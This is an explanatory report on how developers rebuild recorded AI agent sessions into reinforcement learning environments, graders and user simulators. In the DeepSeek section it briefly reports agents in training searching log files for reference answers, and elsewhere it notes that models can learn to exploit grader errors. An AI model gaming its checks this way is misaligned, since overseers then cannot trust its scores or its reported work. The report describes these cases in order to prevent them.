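# Turning deployment traces and agent failures into new reinforcement learning environments

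## What is a training environment, and why is a recorded session not one already?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's booking system, to carry out a request over many steps. The software around the model, called its harness, passes on the model's tool calls, returns the results and usually stores the whole exchange. The stored record of one session is called a trace, or a trajectory in many papers. Companies that run agents for customers accumulate many traces, which show what people ask for, what the agent did and where it failed.

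Developers would like to use this material to improve the next model. But reinforcement learning, a central method for training agents, requires an environment, which is a situation where a model can act many times from the same starting point and receive a score each time. Developers have to build this environment even when they already have a complete trace of somebody doing the task.

### Learning from scored attempts

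Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment-building startups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe the usual cycle. The developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. The model attempts it several times, and each attempt is called a rollout. A grader, which may be a set of automatic tests or a second language model that applies a written rubric, scores every rollout. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make solutions that earn a reward more likely and incorrect ones less likely (*ReSyn*, 2026).

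How strongly a rollout moves the weights depends on how it compares with the other attempts at the same task. In GRPO, a widely used method whose formula appears in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), the software computes an "advantage" for each rollout in a group:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The software then raises or lowers the probability of every word fragment the model produced in that rollout, in proportion to the advantage. Suppose the model tries the bug fix eight times and passes twice, scoring 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

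If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A task's difficulty for the particular model being trained therefore matters a great deal. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task the model already solves about 70% of the time may be too easy to keep.

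Developers vary the formula. Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer, leaves out the division by the standard deviation because, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the division magnifies trivial differences when all the rollouts are equally correct. Suppose eight rollouts all solve the problem, but four lose a hundredth of a point for being long-winded. After the division, the four shorter rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the four longer ones get −1, the same as if four had passed and four had failed.

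The method works best on rollouts from the current version of the model being trained, known as on-policy data. An older version's rollouts show mistakes that the current model may no longer make, and don't show its new ones. To keep its data closer to on-policy, Cursor's system can load new weights into the machines generating a rollout before the rollout finishes.

Traces do have one direct use, in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses without trial and error. *Roller* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents in different harnesses, splits a recorded rollout into pairs of what the model received and what it answered at each call, which can serve as training examples. Imitation needs only one good example per task, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts that differ in quality. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said this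 makes fine-tuning more practical where good solutions are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to get.

Many developers use both methods, starting with imitation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) first trains a coding agent on recorded solutions from a stronger teacher model, so that it learns the general form of a solution. The agent then makes its own attempts, with the teacher's guidance, in environments where it can run code. This second stage is on-policy, meaning the agent trains on its own attempts rather than on the recorded solutions.

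### The parts of an environment

NVIDIA's *Environment Components*, a documentation page for the company's NeMo Gym training software, defines an environment by the agent's task, the actions available to the agent, the state of the world it acts on, and how its performance is scored. In each rollout, the software sets up the starting state, runs the model's tool calls until the model has finished, checks the result and returns a reward. Agents that converse with people also need a conversation partner, which in training is usually a user simulator, a second language model that plays the customer.

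Developers differ on what counts as one environment. Some count an imitation spreadsheet program as a single environment, even if it supports hundreds of tasks. Others count each task, with its own starting files and tests, as a separate environment, which is common in coding.

For example, a trace might record a customer asking an airline's support agent to move a booking from Friday to Thursday. The agent looks up the booking, searches for flights, asks whether a morning departure would work, changes the reservation and reports success.

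| Part of the environment | In the airline example | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | All reservations, schedules and fare rules as they stood before the customer wrote | Part of it: the records that the agent happened to look up |
| Tools | Working search and rebooking functions | Part of them: the calls that the agent made and the results, but not the software that would answer a different call |
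| User | A customer with a goal, preferences and a budget | Part of the user: the messages that this customer sent in reply to this agent |
| Grader | A check that the right seat is booked at a permitted fare | Usually nothing, or a hint such as a thank-you or a complaint |

A trace can run to hundreds of pages and look complete, so it is easy to underestimate how much of the starting state it leaves out. For coding agents, *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the gaps as files the agent never opened, silently installed software, and network resources. The original agent may not have needed any of these, but an agent that takes a different path might.

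The grader is the part most often missing, and the agent's closing message is a poor substitute. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome with the example of booking a flight. The agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Someone who has only the conversation cannot always tell whether it does, even if the customer says thank you, because the customer may not know either.

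### One path, already taken

Suppose a developer wants a newer model to try the airline request. The newer model searches for Wednesday evening flights, which the original agent never did. The trace contains no result for that search, so the attempt stops there. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that a trace "exposes only one path from one initial state."

Running the new model on the live system is rarely an option. Wang and colleagues, who work on agents that operate apps through the screen, point out that real apps are hard to reset and that an agent exploring them can complete real transactions. Eight rollouts of the airline request would change somebody's booking eight times, and the last seven would start from the wrong state.

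A trace also does not specify the rules that produced its events. Two recordings that Wang and colleagues use show an app's home screen, one with Xi'an as the city and one with Beijing. These could be two separate pages, or one page whose city setting differs. Both readings fit the recordings, but a developer would build different software for each. A more serious example comes from the delivery app Meituan, where a first tap on "Disable quick pay" only opens a confirmation and leaves the setting unchanged. When the researchers rebuilt the app using the approach of PhoneWorld, another project from about the same time, the tap switched the setting off at once. A grader that checked only the final setting passed this version, and would have rewarded a model for a single tap that does not disable quick pay in the real app.

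If a developer skipped the rebuilding and put the trace straight into the reinforcement learning formula, GRPO would treat it as a group of one. Its score would equal the group's mean, so its advantage would be zero. Simpler methods avoid this problem by using the raw score in place of the advantage, but the trace still comes from another model or a person, and it usually has no trustworthy score.

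With a working environment, the developer is no longer limited to the recorded attempt. A stronger model can solve the same task better than the agent in the trace did, a grader can check the result, and the model in training can make as many on-policy attempts as the budget allows. According to *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), collecting more or better traces in a fixed environment, which it calls trajectory scaling, gives richer examples of behavior but adds no new tasks or environments.

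Turning traces into environments can be worth the effort. Wang and colleagues built 50 app environments from 1,570 traces of people successfully completing tasks in real apps. Training in 40 of those environments raised a model's success rate on 100 tasks on real devices by 16.3 percentage points. Ordinary customer logs are messier than these traces, which were clean demonstrations with known goals and end points.

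### Why developers want real use

Barber and Denain report that laboratories use environments for reinforcement learning, as benchmarks, and to generate successful rollouts for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is the main use, and an employee of one startup estimated that requests for it outnumber those for benchmarks by perhaps 10 to 20 times. Many environments consist of invented tasks in imitations of popular websites and office programs, and their quality varies. One laboratory researcher complained of a "large amount of useless bad environments" that came from hastily generated, buggy copies of websites. Another stressed that people who write tasks need to know how the tools are used in practice. Companies with their own customers have an advantage here, and Barber and Denain name Cursor as one that can use customer data to build training tasks.

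Small differences between an invented request and a real one can change the difficulty a lot. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports a test by the data company Turing, which built an environment for scheduling meetings. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendar identifiers, but about 40% of the time when the same tasks were written in ordinary language. Real customers seldom know these identifiers, so a developer who includes them will train and test agents on much easier tasks than the ones customers bring.

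Records of real use already go into large training runs in other forms. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the announcement of a model that Cursor trained with SpaceXAI, mentions trillions of tokens (word fragments) of data from developers' interactions with agents. It lists reinforcement learning on realistic problems separately and does not connect the two. The announcement is therefore evidence that model developers value such records, but not that anyone turned these records into environments.

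Even a careful simulation differs from deployment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that simulated coding environments have worked very well for Cursor, partly because a computer is comparatively easy to simulate. The person directing the agent is much harder to simulate. A simulated user introduces errors, and a model can adapt to habits of the simulator that no customer shares.

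In online learning, a company updates a deployed model directly from its live interactions. Cursor deploys a version of Composer, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. The computer and the user are both real, so the company doesn't have to recreate either one, and the short cycle keeps the data on-policy or close to it. But a live request normally comes only once, so the model can't retry it from the same starting point, and the company has to infer a score from the customer's reaction. An environment takes more work to build and is less faithful to real use, but it allows repeated attempts, direct checks of the outcome, and failures that don't affect customers.

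### The batch route in outline

The alternative to online learning is to work in batches. Developers collect traces over some period, build three kinds of things from them, and use those to train or check a later model.

Environments are the basic product. Another is the task sequence, or curriculum. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) explains that the most common form runs from simpler environments to more complex ones, so that the model can build on skills it has already acquired. A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as the model improves. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor found that the model began to solve most of its training problems, and the company selected and created harder ones during the run. The remaining product is tests. A test can have the same starting state, tools and grader as a training environment, but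 developers keep it out of training and use it to compare models or to check whether an old failure has returned. Anthropic advises teams to turn user-reported failures into test cases, so that the tests reflect actual usage.

The work runs roughly in this order:

1. Collect traces that the developer has the right to use, remove private information, and pick out sessions with a clear task.
2. Rebuild the starting state and the tools, filling in what the trace leaves out.
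3. Write a grader and, for conversations, set up a user simulator.
4. Run models in the result, and discard environments that are broken, impossible or too easy.
5. Find where agents fail, create further tasks around those failures, and put them in a useful order.
6. Train the next model, by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on successful rollouts, and check it on the tests before release.

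Most published studies cover one or two of these steps, often using public traces or recordings made for the study rather than private product logs. Developers don't always follow the steps in order, since a failure at step 4 often sends them back to the grader. But they do need to assign each trace to either training or testing before they start building from it, because a single trace can produce material for both, and *What Broke & Why* treats keeping the two separate as non-negotiable.

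## How is a recorded session rebuilt so that an agent can attempt it again?

To rebuild a session, a developer recreates the situation before the agent's first action, with tools that respond to whatever a new agent tries. How closely the developer can do this depends mainly on what was saved at the time. If the whole machine was copied when the session began, the developer can restore the starting state almost exactly. If only the trace was kept, the developer has to infer what they can from the files and replies in it and invent the rest.

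| Method | What somebody must have saved | What the method cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the machine | The disk, and the memory if programs were running, before the agent's first change | Services on other computers |
| Return to a known version of the code | The repository and the identifier of the version | Unsaved changes, installed software, databases, and files kept out of version control |
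| Replay network traffic | Every request and response, plus cookies and page storage | Pages and searches that nobody requested during the recording |
| Rebuild files from the trace | Tool calls and their results, in full | Files the agent never read, and the missing parts of files it read partially |
| Have a model imitate the tools | Traces from the same kind of system | The true reply to any request the traces don't cover |

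Copying the machine and recording its traffic both have to start before the session does. The other methods can often work on traces that a company already has.

### Copying the machine during the session

The Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek trains its agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that software can create and discard in large numbers. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, by Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), describes a function called pack_diff, which can copy a sandbox's disk at any moment. The copy holds only the changes since the sandbox started from its standard image, and the platform can later restore it as a new sandbox. DeepSeek uses this to let agents build environments. One agent installs software and arranges files, and pack_diff saves the result so that other agents can start from it.

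A disk copy contains files but no running programs. If a task begins with a web server already running, the developer needs a copy of the memory too. When DeepSeek's platform pauses a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine, it saves the memory and execution state and shuts the machine down, so that it can later resume from the same point. DeepSeek does this to free memory when a training job stops temporarily, but the same kind of copy could serve as a task's starting state. Anyrun, the platform that runs Cursor's training environments, can copy both files and memory. It can also fork a running environment, which produces a second one in the same state.

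A copy taken at the end of a session contains the agent's solution. Even an early copy may contain leftovers from whoever prepared the task. DeepSeek deletes these leftovers before packing so that reference answers don't end up in the environment. This precaution is reasonable, since Huang and colleagues report that agents in training searched the platform's log files for answers.

A company could copy customers' sessions in the same way if the agent runs on the company's machines. Cursor's customer product, Cloud Agents, already runs on Anyrun, although Cursor describes the copying only as part of training. When an agent works on a customer's own laptop, the company normally cannot copy the machine.

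Running a session's saved commands again can give a different result from the original. DeepSeek once kept a command log so that interrupted rollouts could continue. The sandbox survived an interruption, but the program directing the agent did not, so the training software used the log to work out how far the rollout had got. It reused the recorded result of each finished command instead of running the command again, because a command that adds a line to a file, for example, would add the line twice. DeepSeek has since moved the directing program to a place where it survives interruptions, so it no longer needs the log. A customer's old commands can also give a different result on a clean machine, because a command that downloads software may now fetch a newer version.

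Even a perfect copy of the machine leaves out everything the agent reached over the network. Cursor runs a second copy of its own backend for training, so tools such as code search work as they do in the product. Other internet traffic passes through a gateway that enforces rules on each request and strips sensitive headers. A company whose agent depends on someone else's booking system can't copy that system as easily.

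### Old versions of code and recorded websites

Programmers usually store their code in git, a version control system that keeps every saved version, or commit. Coding tasks therefore have a starting state that nobody had to record separately. Wu and colleagues describe how projects such as SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym use this history. These projects find a past bug fix, return the repository to the commit just before it, give the agent the original bug report, and check its work with the tests that came with the fix.

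To rebuild a customer's session, the developer would need permission to use the code and a trace that records the repository and commit. The commit still might not match what the agent saw, because people often ask for help halfway through a change, when their latest edits exist only on their own disk. Programmers also keep passwords, large data files and local settings out of git. A harness could capture some of what is missing by saving the uncommitted changes when the session starts.

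*TRACE*, a recording tool for browser tasks, captures every request and response while a person completes a task, along with cookies, page contents, screenshots and video. Later, an agent opens the same site in a browser with no internet connection, and the software returns responses from the recording. It first looks for a recorded request with the same method and address. If the address has changed slightly, for example because it contains the current time, the software looks for the most similar one, and a language model can choose between several close matches. The software blocks requests to advertising and tracking services, which the task doesn't need.

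A recording that includes a real password is not safe to share, so *TRACE* moves login credentials into a separate field where a developer can replace them with dummy values. The dummy values work because the recorded website no longer checks them against a real account. The released collection has only six tasks, on sites such as GitHub, Amazon and Airbnb, and took less than 40 minutes to record.

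This method works best when the new agent stays close to the recorded path. If the person searched Airbnb for a weekend in May, the recording contains no results for June. Matching by similarity could return the May results for a June search, and the agent would have no way to detect the mismatch. The tool comes with an example script for testing agents but no systematic results, so how often this happens is unknown.

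### Why a transcript can differ from what the model saw

Methods that start from a trace assume that the trace is accurate, but it may correctly record what happened on the machine and still be wrong about what the model received and wrote. *Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several causes of this problem in KCoder, a production coding agent.

The harness often rewrites the conversation between model calls. It may shorten the history, insert notes from earlier sessions or format a tool call differently. A log of the final conversation then differs from what the model actually received. The log may also leave out the model's private reasoning.

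Another cause is that software can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "unhelpful" as "un" and "helpful", and the software that processes the log might later split it into "unhelp" and "ful". Training on the log would then adjust the probability of tokens that the model never chose.

Production agents also call the model for housekeeping, such as summarizing a long conversation or updating a memory file. In a passive log, these calls can look like part of the agent's work on the task, and a training system would reward or penalize them along with everything else.

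These errors can change training a great deal. Li and colleagues compared the weight update computed from verified tokens alone with the update computed from the full logged response. The two directions had a similarity of 0.076, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and the update from the full response was 2.78 times larger. The researchers present this as a check on their own system, so it doesn't show how large the problem usually is.

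To solve this, the training system controls the session from the beginning. It answers every model call that KCoder makes and stores the exact tokens and their probabilities. A training mode switches off the housekeeping calls. Each remaining request is labeled as coming from the main agent or a helper, and the system rejects unlabeled requests. When the session ends, the system compares the conversation with the stored tokens and trains only on the parts that match.

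None of this can repair an old customer log, because the log lacks the stored tokens. The training mode also turns off memory and summarization, so KCoder in that mode differs somewhat from the product. Li and colleagues don't claim the two are equivalent.

Rebuilding an environment avoids most of the token problem, because a model makes new rollouts whose tokens the training system can record exactly. The developer uses the trace only as evidence of what was on the machine, but the trace must contain complete tool results. If the harness replaced a file's contents with a summary before the log was saved, the developer cannot recover the file from the log.

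### Rebuilding the files from the trace

Terminal-Universe, released in September 2026 by Wu and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the most detailed published attempt to rebuild workspaces from traces alone. Its traces of command-line agents come from six public collections. Several of these record agents attempting prepared programming tasks, so they are not logs from a commercial product.

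The first stage, called replay, goes through the trace in order and finds each time the agent read, wrote or edited a file. It restores the files that existed before the session, using the earliest version of each that the trace shows from before the agent's first change, and leaves out files the agent created. It stores the agent's changes separately, since putting them in the workspace would give away the solution.

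Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to fix a sales report that counts refunds as sales, and the trace contains six file operations:

1. The agent reads all of `report.py`.
2. It reads the first 40 lines of `loader.py`, which has 200 lines.
3. It edits `report.py` so that the total leaves out refunds.
4. It creates `test_report.py` to test the fix.
5. It reads `report.py` again and notices that the fix breaks on days without sales.
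6. It edits `report.py` a second time.

| File | What replay restores | What replay withholds |
|---|---|---|
| `report.py` | The version from step 1, with the bug | Both edits, and the half-fixed version from step 5 |
| `loader.py` | The 40 lines from step 2 | Nothing, but the other 160 lines are missing from the trace |
| `test_report.py` | Nothing | The whole file, because the agent created it |
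| `sales.csv`, which the agent never opened | Nothing | Nothing, because the trace doesn't contain it |

If replay used the latest version of each file, the new agent would find the report already fixed, and with the versions from step 5 it would find half the work done. The versions from step 1 contain the bug, but the program can't run because most of `loader.py` and all of the sales data are missing.

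The second stage, completion, fills these gaps. A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, works as an agent inside the partial workspace. It receives the user's request, a list of the restored files, and instructions to make the task solvable without solving it. It can write missing code, data and settings and install software the project needs, but it must not write tests for the requested change or comments that reveal where the change belongs. In the sales example, it would write the rest of `loader.py` and make up a `sales.csv` that includes some refunds.

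The invented data could change the task. For example, the shop's real file may have marked some refunds with a negative price and others with a code, and this inconsistency may have been the hard part of the job. If it doesn't appear in the trace, the completion agent will probably invent a tidier file.

The completion agent creates most of the files in the workspace. In the command-line traces, replay restored an average of 2.9 files per workspace, and completion raised the average to 22.4. The median workspace had no lines of source code after replay, partly because replay withholds whatever the original agent wrote, and 316 lines after completion. These workspaces are therefore more like new projects built around a few real files than copies of the originals.

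Wu and colleagues inspected 30 completed workspaces by hand and found no solutions to the tasks. In 22 of the workspaces, the agent had added only files that supported the task. The other eight contained substantial material that the task didn't need.

The third stage is a sufficiency check. Another agent decides whether the workspace gives a capable programmer enough to make a serious attempt. It can read files and run commands but can't change anything. A workspace can pass with software packages missing if the project's files say which ones to install, but not if it lacks a module or data file that the task depends on. Among the command-line workspaces, 40.2% passed after replay alone and 93.5% after completion.

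The check assesses only whether the right material is present. It doesn't test whether the project runs or compare the workspace with the original. Qwen3.7-Max both completes the workspace and checks it, so it may overlook its own mistakes. Running the environment is a stricter test. Li and colleagues did this with 14,601 ready-made command-line environments before training KCoder's model and marked 6.9% as invalid, mostly because they failed the checks on their starting state.

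Terminal-Universe also runs every workspace on the same version of Ubuntu, a common Linux system, instead of recreating each original machine. This takes fewer resources, but projects that need unusual system software may behave differently than they did for the original user.

Companies with deployed agents may have an advantage here over researchers using public traces, because a customer often returns to the same project many times and each session reveals different files. Wu and colleagues suggest replaying these sessions together to recover more of the workspace than any single trace contains. The developer would need to track the order of the sessions, because a file the agent edited on Monday is part of the starting state on Tuesday.

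### Four ways to pose a task

Once the workspace is finished, the agent still needs a task to attempt in it. Wu and colleagues create tasks in four ways, and in only one of these they try to recover what the original user wanted.

**Intent recovery** turns the user's messages into one self-contained request. If the shop owner first asked for correct totals and later added that the report must keep its layout, the recovered task includes both. It leaves out later messages about unrelated work. The model that writes the task can use the agent's actions to interpret the user's messages, but it may include only requirements the user stated. Otherwise the task could require choices the original agent made, such as the name of a function, that the user never asked for.

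**Single-workspace synthesis** ignores the original request. A model explores the workspace and proposes five new tasks, and the system picks a valid one at random. One original trace was about improving the appearance and accessibility of a web application called MirrorBrain. The new tasks included improving error handling, classifying web addresses more reliably, and merging records from two sources without duplicates. None of these was in the original session, but they all concern code in the project.

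**Cross-workspace synthesis** pairs a rebuilt project that lacks a feature with another that has it. The agent must add the feature to the first project and may read the second but not change it. In one pair of encryption projects, the first could create keys, encrypt and sign but not decrypt, while the second could do all four. The task description includes an instruction to study the second project but omits details the agent will need, such as how the programs pad a message before encrypting it. Qwen3.7-Max solved 49.2% of these tasks on the first attempt, compared with 72.3% of the single-workspace ones.

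**Multi-round continuation** starts with a solved task and adds up to six requests from a user simulator. One session involved a program that processes sensor readings. The simulated user asked for it to accept different input files, then to remember what it had already processed, and then to raise alerts. The workspace carries over between requests, so an early mistake can cause problems later.

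The last three ways use automatic tests, which an agent writes, to decide which solutions to keep. Intent recovery has no such filter.

### What training on rebuilt workspaces achieved

Wu and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Max solve tasks in the rebuilt workspaces, then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to imitate the solutions. The main training set had about 32,000 solutions from the three task formats that use automatic tests. They evaluated the trained model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks written by experts. Before training, they removed traces derived from Terminal-Bench and searched the rest for text that overlapped with the benchmark.

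The smaller model's score rose from 46.2% to 58.1% in Terminus2, the benchmark's own harness, and from 47.8% to 58.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, so the gain does not depend on one harness. Its teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 74.5% in Terminus2, so training closed a little over two fifths of the gap between them. Each task in EvoCode-Bench v2 is a series of 5 to 15 requests about the same project, and the benchmark gives credit only for the requests completed before the first failure. The smaller model's score on it rose from 6.3 to 20.1.

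In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether training on solutions to the rebuilt tasks works better than training on the original traces. They trained one copy of the smaller model on about 35,800 source traces and another on the same number of new solutions to the recovered tasks. Averaged over the two harnesses, the model scored 47.0% before training, 36.7% after training on the source traces, and 52.1% after training on the new solutions.

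Some of the 15-point difference must come from better and more consistent demonstrations rather than from the rebuilt environments. Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than the one being trained, produced all the new solutions, whereas the source traces came from various other agents.

Another experiment partly separates these effects by training a model on Qwen3.7-Max's solutions from workspaces that had gone through replay but not completion. All scores below are from Terminus2.

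| Training data | Who solved the tasks | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.2% |
| Source traces | The original agents | 40.3% |
| New solutions, replayed files only | Qwen3.7-Max | 48.7% |
| New solutions, completed workspaces | Qwen3.7-Max | 52.9% |

The last two rows use the same tasks and the same teacher, so the 4.2-point difference comes from completing the workspaces. The exact size of this gain is uncertain because the replay-only model's scores varied by about 3.5 points between test runs. The increase from 40.3% to 48.7% could come from the stronger teacher, the rebuilt workspace, or both, since the experiment changed them together. A fairer test would have the original agents solve the recovered tasks again, or have Qwen3.7-Max solve similar tasks in environments not built from traces.

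An incomplete environment also affects the training data. In the replay-only solutions, Qwen3.7-Max often created the files missing from the workspace before starting on the user's request. The smaller model then learned partly to fix broken workspaces, which may be useful but isn't what the original users wanted.

All of these gains come from supervised fine-tuning, and nobody has shown with these workspaces that reinforcement learning would add more. Reinforcement learning would need more reliable tests, because a model that makes thousands of scored attempts can learn to exploit an error that may let only a few bad solutions into a fine-tuning set. The tasks would also have to suit the smaller model's ability, but the pass rates above are for its teacher.

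### When a model imitates the tools

File replay works because a coding agent's tools mostly read and change files, and a standard computer can supply whatever else they need. The airline agent from the previous section is harder to handle because its tools belong to a booking system that the developer may not be able to copy. Wang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in phone apps by writing new software for each app. A developer could instead have a language model predict the real system's replies, which takes less work.

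The simplest version needs only a prompt, which in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) includes an example conversation. When the agent calls a tool, the simulating model includes a related result from the example in its reply, or makes up a reasonable one if the example has none. The airline agent would get real results for flights on Thursday and invented ones for Wednesday evening.

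Invented replies must stay consistent over a long session. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes `report.txt`. The command prints nothing, so the conversation contains no direct evidence that it worked. If the agent tries to open the file many steps later, the simulator must still account for the deletion and return an error.

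The Trace2Env system first turns old traces into a "worldbook", which describes the available tools, the facts that can change during a session, the rules that seem to govern those changes, and the recorded replies that support each rule. One rule might be that attempts to read a file fail after it is deleted. If a trace contradicts a rule, the system narrows the rule or marks it as tentative.

During a new session, the simulating model looks up relevant parts of the worldbook, then proposes a reply and a list of changes to the state. Ordinary software checks the changes against the rules before storing them. The system also keeps general knowledge separate from the facts of one session. For example, an old trace may show how the computer prints a text file, but that doesn't mean the file exists in the new session. If the stored state has no information about a file, the simulator treats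 it as unknown, not missing.

Long and colleagues tested Trace2Env in nine environments, including command lines, an online shop and an employee benefits system. Its individual replies were closer to the real ones than those of a model with an ordinary prompt. To test longer sessions, they had an agent play simulations of two text-based games, then ran its actions in the real games. More of the actions remained valid than when a model with an ordinary prompt simulated the games. These tests measure how faithful the simulation is, but they don't show whether an agent trained in it would improve. Text games also have simpler rules than a company's booking system.

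Developers can also train a model specifically for this job. The Qwen team trained *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict the replies of seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web pages and phone apps. The recordings came from agents the team ran on its own machines, from its earlier model development and from public sources such as recorded command-line sessions. The team reports that using the model as a simulator for reinforcement learning improved agents more than training in real environments alone.

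Part of the benefit came from control over the simulated world. A developer can instruct the simulator to simulate running out of disk space during an installation, or to return incomplete search results so that the agent has to ask again. These problems may be rare in real environments, but a developer who has seen one in a customer's trace could reproduce it in the simulator.

The simulator still can't supply facts it was never given. For the airline request, it can produce a believable list of flights and a confirmation number, but they don't come from a real database. Unless the developer keeps a separate record of the reservations, a grader can check whether the agent booked the right seat only against the simulator's own account.

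## What replaces the user and the judge of the result?

A rebuilt workspace still lacks the user, who in the original session answered the agent's questions, corrected its mistakes, added requests and decided whether the result was good enough. Developers usually split these jobs between a user simulator, which takes over the conversation, and a grader, which scores the result.

### Why recorded messages don't fit a new attempt

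Sending the recorded messages to the new agent in their original order is the simplest way to replace the user, but it fails as soon as the new agent does something different. In the airline example, the original agent asked whether a morning departure would work, and the customer might have replied, "Yes, if it's before ten." That reply makes no sense if a newer agent offers an afternoon flight without asking anything. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who complains that a coding agent committed a change too early. A new agent that waits would get the same complaint about a commit it never made. Recorded messages can also help a new agent unfairly, for example if a correction names the file with the bug before the agent has looked for it.

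Developers could instead give a language model the user's overall goal and let it improvise. The model would respond to whatever the agent does, but it might ask for things the real user never wanted, and the task would drift from the recorded one. Two projects from 2026 try to avoid both problems by tying the simulator to one particular session. Both use coding sessions that developers had made public and test existing agents with their simulators rather than train new ones.

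### SWE-Together: choosing when to speak

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, a benchmark that Meta released in June, turned 109 recorded coding sessions into tasks with a simulated user. They started from 11,260 sessions, so fewer than 1% became tasks. The construction has three steps:

1. Fixed rules remove unsuitable sessions. A session must contain several genuine messages from the user, concrete work by the agent, and enough information to identify a public, reasonably mature repository. The rules also exclude sessions in which the person wrote most of the final change.
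2. A language model reads a summary of each remaining session and decides whether an agent could redo the main work on an isolated machine. It rejects sessions that were mainly about deploying software, using private credentials or managing pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project). A session that merely ended with a pull request can stay.
3. An agent in a sandbox downloads the repository at the right commit, works out how to run its tests, writes further checks and writes the instructions for the user simulator. It then audits the finished task.

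During a rollout, the software consults the simulator each time the agent finishes a turn. The simulator chooses one of five actions:

| Action | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|
| NO-OP | Stays silent and lets the agent continue |
| QUESTION | Asks for clarification |
| REDIRECT | Steers the agent away from an unproductive approach |
| NEW-REQUIREMENT | Adds a follow-up request |
| CHECK-EXTERNAL | Asks the agent to inspect something outside the conversation |

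NO-OP is the default. The agent then receives a neutral instruction to continue, and the user's next recorded request remains available for later.

The other actions depend on conditions that a model derives in advance from the recorded session. The model lists what the user wanted and the situation in which each follow-up message arose. At each turn, the simulator compares these conditions with a summary of the new agent's latest work, including its reply and file changes, and also considers its own earlier decisions. Suppose the shop owner from the previous section complained about the sales report's layout after the original agent changed it. The simulator should hold this complaint back until the new agent changes the layout too.

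Wu, Zhao and colleagues report two measures of the conversation. Intent Coverage checks the simulator. A model breaks the original session into separate requests and matches the simulator's messages against them:

Intent Coverage = 0.70 × recall + 0.30 × precision

Recall measures how completely the simulator passed on the original requests, and precision measures how well its messages stayed within what the user had asked for. Recall counts for more because leaving out a request can change the task.

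User Correction measures how much steering the agent needed:

User Correction = number of explicit corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

An explicit correction states that the work is wrong or incomplete, while a nudge only hints at it. An agent that received two corrections and one nudge would score 2.2. New requests, neutral questions and approvals don't affect the score.

Seven models attempted every task twice in the same harness. A rollout passed if it scored at least 0.85 out of 1 on the task's rubric.

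| Model | Rollouts that passed | Mean rubric score | User Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 0.801 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 0.763 | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 0.755 | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 0.735 | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 0.729 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 0.679 | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 0.630 | 2.17 |

Models that passed more often needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92 across only seven models. Some of this link is expected, since a model that makes more mistakes gives the simulator more to correct.

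Intent Coverage was between 0.70 and 0.72 for six of the models and 0.68 for GPT-5.5, so the simulator treated the models about equally. But recall was only 0.71 to 0.74. The rubric can include requirements the original user added partway through, so an agent could lose points for a request the simulator never made.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues also asked four people to compare pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and say which was real. They picked the simulated user 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The simulator's messages therefore sound natural, but this test doesn't show whether it objects to the right things.

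### SWE-WhatIf: working from what the user wanted

SWE-Together's simulator can choose when to send a message, but the recorded messages largely determine the content and order. Kim and colleagues (November 2026) replace the recorded messages with a model of what the user wanted. The model consists of the results or information the user was after (intents), the criteria for satisfying each intent, and the conditions under which the user raised or dropped it.

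In the sales example, one intent might be to get a corrected report, with the criterion that its layout stays the same. Suppose a new agent leaves the layout alone at first but renames the columns while fixing a later problem. A scripted complaint about moved columns wouldn't fit, but a simulator given the criterion can still generate a complaint about the new names.

After each agent turn, a language model judges the agent's work against the criteria and conditions. The software then updates the state of each intent. An intent is blocked until its conditions are met, open until the simulated user mentions it, and raised after that. The simulated user can also drop an intent that no longer applies, or abandon one after the agent makes no progress for several turns. Finally, the language model chooses which open intents to mention and writes the reply, imitating the length, punctuation and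 formality of the real user's messages.

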